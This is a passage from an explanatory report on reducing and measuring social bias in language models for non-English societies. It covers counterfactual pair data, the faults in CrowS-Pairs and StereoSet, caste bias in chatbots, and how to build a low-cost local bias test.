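Borrowing makes the most sense for gender, because English pairs cover it well and many stereotypes about jobs and family roles overlap between countries. It makes the least sense for caste or local ethnic groups, which standard English term lists leave out. A partial solution is to select English sentences about the country, as Vashishtha and colleagues did, then swap the local groups in them and translate the results, though someone local still has to choose the groups.

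| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| Machine translation into the language is good | Translate finished pairs and train on them together with English ones |
| Neighbouring languages have pairs too | Also try pooling, and compare the results for each language |
| There is plenty of local text and few words change with gender | Use a corrected term list |
| Many words change with gender and translation is poor | Write a few hundred pairs by hand |
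| Nobody can train the model, but its internals are accessible | Try projection, with a careful test of grammar |
| The groups or stereotypes are specific to the society | Collect local stereotypes first |

English pairs alone are hard to recommend in any of these situations. They are useful mainly as a baseline for the other options.

Whichever set a project borrows, it needs a local check before anyone relies on the model:

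1. **Measure the untreated model first.** If it already shows little bias on locally written sentences, further training can push it past 50 in the other direction. Use several hundred test pairs. With 400, a model that picks at random will be about 2 points from 50 on average, compared with 6.3 points with 40.
2. **Read 200 of the borrowed pairs.** At a minute per pair, two readers need about seven hours in total. They should count pairs that have lost their contrast separately from pairs that are merely awkward. Maltese CDA reduced bias even though a quarter of the swaps had grammatical errors, but a pair of identical sentences can't balance anything.
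3. **Train a second copy on the same text without swaps.** If it improves as much as the first, the swaps have done nothing.
4. **Test ordinary use.** Give both copies everyday questions in the language, and check that they answer correctly, grammatically and in that language.
5. **Test groups that the pairs don't cover.** Given the side effects described in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation*, a model trained on translated gender pairs should also face questions about local religions and ethnic groups.

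If the model trained on borrowed pairs doesn't do clearly better than the copy trained without swaps, the project should spend its remaining money on a few hundred pairs by local writers instead of on translating more English ones.

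## Testing the result, and what stays hidden without local data

A lower bias score after training doesn't prove that a model has become fairer, because the score can also fall if the model memorises sentence patterns from the pairs or gets worse at the language. A project team can rule out most such explanations by running four checks on the original model, the debiased model and a copy trained on the same text without swaps.

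| Check | Question | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs | Does the model treat both versions of a text alike? | The test pairs may be too similar to the training pairs |
| Stereotype test | Does the model prefer stereotyped statements? | The items may be faulty or irrelevant to the society |
| Real task with swapped names or groups | Would users get different treatment? | Names reveal several things at once, and answers vary by chance |
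| General ability in the language | Does the model still work? | A good average can hide particular losses |

Testing on held-out pairs takes almost no extra work because the writers have already produced them. Testing on real tasks takes more, since someone has to read the answers. The ability check comes last, but a bad result on it casts doubt on all the other results.

### Held-out pairs

The test is too easy if the project chooses its held-out pairs, the ones it keeps out of the training data, at random. Suppose writers combine 50 sentence patterns with 20 jobs to make 1,000 pairs. If the project holds out a random tenth of them, almost every pattern and job in the test will also be in the training data. If it instead holds out every pair that uses any of 10 chosen patterns or 5 chosen jobs, 600 pairs remain for training, and 50 of the held-out pairs have both a new pattern and a new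 job.

Testing one attribute at a time can also hide a bias. Suppose a model recommends management jobs to 60% each of local men and foreign women, but to only 40% each of local women and foreign men. If the four groups are the same size, men and women both average 50%, and so do locals and foreigners.

Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Vinaspre and colleagues had five Llama-based models recommend occupations, varying the person's country and pronouns (*Proceedings of the 6th Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, 2025). Even when a model's recommendations were equal overall across genders or countries, they were still biased for particular combinations of the two.

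### Faults in the stereotype tests

Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined random samples of about 100 items from each of four bias tests. The title refers to a StereoSet item that is meant to test for racial stereotypes but begins with a remark about liking salmon. Only 3% of the CrowS-Pairs sample had none of the faults they listed. For StereoSet, the figure was 6% for fill-in-the-gap items and 0% for items with a choice of next sentence.

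| Fault | Example from CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|
| No disadvantaged group | A Scottish horse or an American horse |
| Groups of different kinds | "stubborn like an Italian" or like "a spoiled brat" |
| Several changes at once | "He is Asian and nerdy" or "She is white and outgoing" |
| One version makes no sense | Vince was poor, or rich, "so he had very little money" |
| Very different word frequencies | A construction worker's wheelbarrow or wheelchair |

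Even if basic errors such as misspellings and extra changes were ignored, only 7% of CrowS-Pairs items would be sound. Nangia and colleagues had reported a validation rate of 80% for their dataset, but they relied on crowdworkers, while Blodgett and colleagues were researchers who checked for a long list of faults. *Blind Men and the Elephant*, a 2025 comparison of the two datasets, follows Blodgett and colleagues' guidelines to clean up the items before using them.

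The faults may matter less for the overall score than the 3% suggests. Névéol, Dupont and colleagues (2022) corrected three kinds of fault in 150 pairs when they translated the test for *French CrowS-Pairs*. They also removed items too closely tied to American culture. English models scored about the same on the revised English version as on the original, but the corrections covered only some of the faults on the longer list.

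Many faulty items simply add noise. Suppose 40% of a test's items contain no real stereotype, and a model chooses between their two sentences at random. If it picks the stereotype in 70% of the sound items, it scores

0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 62

If debiasing lowers the 70 to 60, the score falls only from 62 to 56, so the test understates both the bias and the improvement. In the item about Vince, any model that understands the sentence will prefer "poor", which the test counts as the stereotype, so a model's score can improve because it understands the sentence less well.

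The ideal score of 50 is also questionable. Blodgett and colleagues point out that one item contrasts saving the children of Ethiopia with killing them, and a model should not find these equally likely. A score based on which sentence the model finds more likely doesn't measure whether it would ever write either of them.

### When the measures disagree

FairBERTa improved on most bias measures but got worse on others, and such mixed results are common. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, from the same workshop proceedings, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues tested models in three ways. Giving a model a persona made almost no difference to its score on a general-knowledge test. The model showed clearer signs of bias when grading a user's answers, and its advice on salary negotiations was strongly biased.

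These results are compatible, because a factual question has the same answer for everyone, while salary advice leaves more room for assumptions about the person. A project should therefore choose the measure closest to the model's intended use. It should do so before training begins, because a project that chooses afterwards can nearly always find a measure that improved. It should also publish its results on the other measures.

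### Swapping names in a real task

A recent test of this kind comes from India, where surnames often indicate caste, the hereditary group into which a person is born. The hierarchy runs from Brahmins at the top to Dalits, once called "untouchables", at the bottom.

*How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2026) compares chatbots' answers about people with different surnames. Asked about a successful entrepreneur called Sunita Kamble, Gemini described a Dalit woman who had founded a sustainable packaging company and created opportunities for marginalised women. When the surname was Sharma, it described the founder of a health-technology company with venture capital and a place on several "30 Under 30" lists. Only the woman named Sharma was presented as a leader in the technology sector. A stereotype test that asked whether Dalits are uneducated would miss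 this difference.

One pair of answers is weak evidence, however. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, and the second woman's first name, Meena, was different as well as her surname. A team can collect many answers for each surname and count how often they mention, say, technology. With 100 answers per surname, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

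Even a consistent difference may have several causes, because a surname can suggest region, religion and class as well as caste. It helps to use several names for each group and to add a version that states the group directly.

### General ability

The last check is whether the model still works in the language. Large languages increasingly have good tests for this. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* describes one for which experts on Indian languages and culture wrote the questions, ideal answers and grading criteria. Most small languages have nothing similar, and a test translated from English may mainly measure knowledge of American topics.

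A simple substitute is to ask the debiased model and the copy trained without swaps the same 50 everyday questions. A native speaker reads each pair of answers without knowing which model wrote which, and picks the better one. If the speaker prefers the same model at least 33 times out of 50, the difference is probably real. The questions should require full-sentence answers, because a model that only has to choose between ready-made answers can do well even if its grammar has deteriorated.

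### Low bias or poor understanding

A model may appear unbiased only because it understands the language poorly. Zhou and Lu explain Qwen 2.5's low bias score in Thai this way, since the model doesn't officially support Thai. The table shows the average scores for all six models they tested, where 0 means no bias.

| Model | English | Chinese | Russian | Indonesian | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
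| mBERT | 46.76 | 57.91 | 49.82 | 58.92 | 90.69 |
| XLM-R | 37.06 | 50.79 | 38.30 | 50.40 | 63.41 |
| XGLM | 17.57 | 21.71 | 25.37 | 18.63 | 21.80 |
| Gemma 3 | 17.48 | 26.51 | 31.36 | 15.16 | 31.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 11.43 | 26.40 | 13.11 | 24.59 | 12.96 |
| Llama 3 | 7.68 | 11.04 | 10.56 | 9.13 | 10.21 |

The explanation is plausible, but Zhou and Lu didn't test it. Qwen's scores in English and Russian, which it does support, are about as low as its score in Thai. They also attribute the very high Thai scores of other models to a lack of Thai training text, so the same shortage is supposed to raise the score in those models and lower it in Qwen.

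Both effects are possible because of how the score works. For each pair of sentences s and s̄, it uses the size of the gap between the model's scores:

bias = average of |score(s) − score(s̄)| / average size of the model's scores

The measure takes the absolute value of the gap, so it also counts a preference for the anti-stereotype as bias. A model that handles Thai poorly might give vague predictions with small gaps or erratic predictions with large ones, and neither result would show what it has learned about social groups.

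Other results also suggest that poor understanding can hide bias. *JBBQ* (Yanaka, Han and colleagues, workshop proceedings) found that larger Japanese models answered questions more accurately but had higher bias scores. *Your Stereotypical Mileage may Vary* (Fort, Alonso Alemany and colleagues, 2024) reports that on CrowS-Pairs in Maltese, the multilingual models mBERT and XLM-R scored 52.5 and 48.1, while the Maltese model BERTu scored 55.4. The multilingual models might be fairer, or they might just know less Maltese.

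A comprehension test can help distinguish these explanations. Each item has two sentences, one sensible and one absurd, written with the same vocabulary as the bias items. For example, "The farmer planted rice" could be paired with "The farmer planted thunder". A few items should also test whether the model can answer basic questions about the groups, such as where they live.

Suppose a model understands a share k of the items and guesses on the rest. If it gets a share a of the comprehension items right, then

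k = 2a − 1

Its stereotype score on the items it understands is then roughly

50 + (overall score − 50) / k

Here are two invented models with the same overall score:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype score | 53 | 53 |
| Comprehension items right | 95% | 60% |
| Share understood (k) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Estimated score on items understood | 53 | 65 |

Model A shows little bias. Model B may be strongly biased on the few sentences it understands, but the estimate is very imprecise. With 200 bias items, the overall score has a margin of about 7 points, and dividing by 0.2 widens it to 35 points. It's best not to publish a bias score for a model like B. A reasonable cutoff for publishing is 80% of comprehension items right.

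### What translated tests miss

Most of CrowS-Pairs, an American bias test, could be translated into French, but many items needed local changes. Névéol and colleagues translated 1,467 of the 1,508 items and had to drop the other 41, such as one about a horse's reaction to members of the Ku Klux Klan. They adapted names in 361 pairs, and replaced Mexicans who love to cook tacos with Moroccans who love to make couscous. Other stereotypes, such as the police officer who eats too many doughnuts, don't exist in France.

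Volunteers also added 210 new pairs based on stereotypes that French people would recognise, including some about regional accents and people from particular parts of France. The multilingual model mBERT scored 50.2 on the translated pairs, which suggests no bias, but 57.1 on the new ones.

This difference is suggestive, but with only 210 new pairs, the margin of error is nearly 7 points. The new pairs show that a model can look neutral on one set of stereotypes and not on another. But the three French models in the study all scored lower on the new pairs than on the translated ones, so translated tests don't necessarily underestimate bias.

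Scores in different languages also don't measure exactly the same thing, because grammar sometimes prevents translators from making a pair differ in only one word. Fort and colleagues, a team of more than 20 people, extended the test to seven more languages. In French, they found 252 pairs that differed in more than one word and couldn't correct 75 of them because of grammar, compared with only one of 275 in English.

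France and the United States have much in common, so a translated test probably misses more between countries that are less alike. Khandelwal, Tonneau and colleagues (2023) wrote *Indian-BhED*, a test for India, instead of translating one. It has 106 items about caste and 123 about religion, all in English. They drew on earlier studies and the lead author's own knowledge, then revised the items with advice from three professors in India.

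The table compares the results with those on American gender and race items from CrowS-Pairs. It shows the percentage of items on which each model preferred the stereotype.

| Model | Caste | Religion (India) | Gender (US) | Race (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79.5 | 70.5 | 50.9 | 61.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 56.6 | 72.4 | 68.6 | 63.5 |
| XLM-R | 62.4 | 52.3 | 50.8 | 46.5 |
| Average of ten models | 61.2 | 65.8 | 58.7 | 54.8 |

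Testing GPT-3.5 only for American gender bias would have revealed almost none. All ten models scored higher for Indian religion than for either American axis, though sometimes only slightly. The results for caste were less consistent, with four models, including Llama 2 13B, scoring lower for caste than for either American axis.

The comparison isn't entirely fair. The Indian items are blunt, such as "The violent community is Muslim", with "Buddhist" as the alternative. The CrowS-Pairs items are more varied and often faulty, even after Khandelwal and colleagues removed many of the worst, which adds noise and pulls scores towards 50. Still, noise can't easily explain why GPT-3.5 scored 79.5 on caste. The researchers got this score by making the model choose a word, but calculated the other models' scores from probabilities.

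### What happens without local data

If a society can't produce its own pairs or tests, nobody treats bias against the groups that existing term lists leave out. Even Indian-BhED uses only two categories for caste, with "Dalit" standing for all the lower castes. India has more than 3,000 castes and subcastes, according to *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025). The government's category of Other Backward Classes, which is separate from the one that includes Dalits, covers about 35% of the population. A term list that swapped only "Brahmin" and "Dalit" would leave out words for most of these people.

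Borrowed data also imposes foreign categories. StereoSet often labels nationalities as races, and a project that translates it inherits this confusion. Even family words can be mistranslated. *Tackling Language Modelling Bias in Support of Linguistic Diversity* (Bella, Helm and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "My brother is three years younger than me". Hungarian normally uses different words for older and younger brothers, and translation systems chose the word for an older brother, which made the sentence absurd. A translated term list with one word for "brother" could put the same error into thousands of training pairs.

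A developer may then declare a model fair on evidence that has little to do with the society. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 showed 30% less political bias than earlier models. A buyer in India could easily take "least biased" to cover caste, which OpenAI didn't claim. MIT Technology Review found caste bias in both GPT-5 and OpenAI's video generator, Sora, according to an excerpt published by The Living Library.

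Finally, decisions pass to developers far away, who choose which groups count, how much bias is acceptable and when to stop testing. This consequence is the hardest to measure. Bella and colleagues offer some figures, but for a different problem from group bias. They define "language modelling bias" as uneven performance across languages, and measure it as

b = standard deviation of performance / average performance

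If a system works equally well in every language, b is 0. For five Google models answering questions in 12 languages, b ranged from 0.31 for the smallest PaLM model to 0.05 for PaLM 2, the most capable of the five. b was 0.49 for Google Translate's handling of family words in five languages, based on 50 English sentences.

These figures show that some systems serve some languages much worse than others. Bella and colleagues also argue that researchers who don't understand a language can't judge their own data, and that its speakers should have decision-making power and property rights over the results. The first claim has good examples behind it, such as systems trained on text in the wrong language. The second is mainly about justice. The paper doesn't test whether community control makes models less biased, but one can accept the claim without evidence that it does.

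### Harm in actual use

Most of the evidence so far comes from tests, but some comes from users. The Living Library's excerpt describes a Dalit man called Singha, the first in his family to graduate from college. He had grown up hearing that Dalits were unworthy of the teaching career he wanted, and had overcome the shame this caused. An experience with ChatGPT while he was writing an academic cover letter brought the pain back. He said it "reaffirms who is normal or fit to write an academic cover letter".

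This is a documented harm to someone's dignity. It doesn't show how many users have similar experiences, or whether anyone has lost a job as a result. Establishing either would require complaints, records of decisions or a controlled trial, which a society with no local test is also unlikely to have. The absence of recorded harm in a small language is therefore weak evidence that no harm occurs.

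### Whether newer models make local pairs unnecessary

Perhaps better general training will solve the problem without any local pairs. A model that represents people and context more accurately might rely less on stereotypes, and training it to be fair to some groups might make it fairer to others.

Some evidence supports this. Llama 3 had the lowest score in all five of Zhou and Lu's languages, including Thai, which they attribute to its training to follow human preferences. But they didn't compare versions with and without this training, and all their test items came from an American dataset. In Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues' study of job recommendations, the models trained to follow instructions were consistently the least biased. Khadka and Bhattarai found that large language models showed less gender bias than conventional systems when translating between Nepali and English. OpenAI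 reports that its models have improved significantly on Indian languages but still have substantial room to improve. However, its test measures knowledge and reasoning, not bias.

The results on local groups are less encouraging. GPT-5 still showed caste bias in late 2025, and Gemini's descriptions of entrepreneurs still differed by surname in 2026. In the SAFARI study, newer models endorsed African stereotypes more often than their predecessors. According to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, Grok was more likely than other chatbots in 2026 to keep a Dalit person's surname and identity in its answers and to present experience of caste as expertise.

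General training thus seems to help most with gender and with languages that have plenty of text. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't support relying on it for caste and local ethnic groups. Newer models may well improve, but nobody can tell whether they have improved for a particular group without a test that includes that group, so a society that decides not to write training pairs still needs local test items.

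### A short local test before any training

The best first step for a small team is to write such a test. Névéol and colleagues estimate that adding their 210 French pairs took about 10 hours, or roughly three minutes per pair. At that rate and a wage of 20 dollars an hour, a useful test costs less than 500 dollars.

| Part | Amount | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype pairs about two or three local groups | 200 | 10 |
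| Comprehension items with the same vocabulary | 100 | 5 |
| Second reader's check of all the items | 300 | 5 |
| Real task: 10 requests, two names, 10 answers each | 200 answers to read | 3 |

The known faults of older tests suggest some rules for writing the pairs:

1. Use a stereotype that several local people recognise, and write down why it is harmful.
2. Compare groups of the same kind, such as two castes or two regions.
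3. Change only the group, and check that both sentences make sense.
4. If other words would have to agree with the group, rephrase the sentence. Instead of the French *bavardes* (talkative), which has a different form for men, Névéol and colleagues used *parlent à tort et à travers* (talk without thinking), which doesn't change.
5. Write down what a fair model should do with the pair. Equal probability isn't always right.

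With 200 pairs, a score between about 43 and 57 is consistent with no overall preference, so a test of this size can detect a strong bias but not a slight one. The team should also look at each group separately, since opposite biases can cancel out in the overall score.

When the team compares two versions of a model, it should count the pairs on which their results differ. If they differ on 40 of the 200, chance alone could easily produce a net change of 12 pairs, or 6 percentage points, so a smaller improvement isn't convincing.

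The results also show where to spend money next:

| Comprehension | Stereotype test and real task | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | Any result | Collect ordinary text or try a stronger model |
| Good | Little bias | Don't train, but test other groups |
| Good | Clear bias | Try a written instruction first, then write training pairs |

Névéol and colleagues warn that a test becomes pointless once a model has trained on it. The team should therefore keep at least half the test items unpublished and off any online service that may use them for training. It can then run the same test on each new model, including those from developers who have never heard of the groups it covers.
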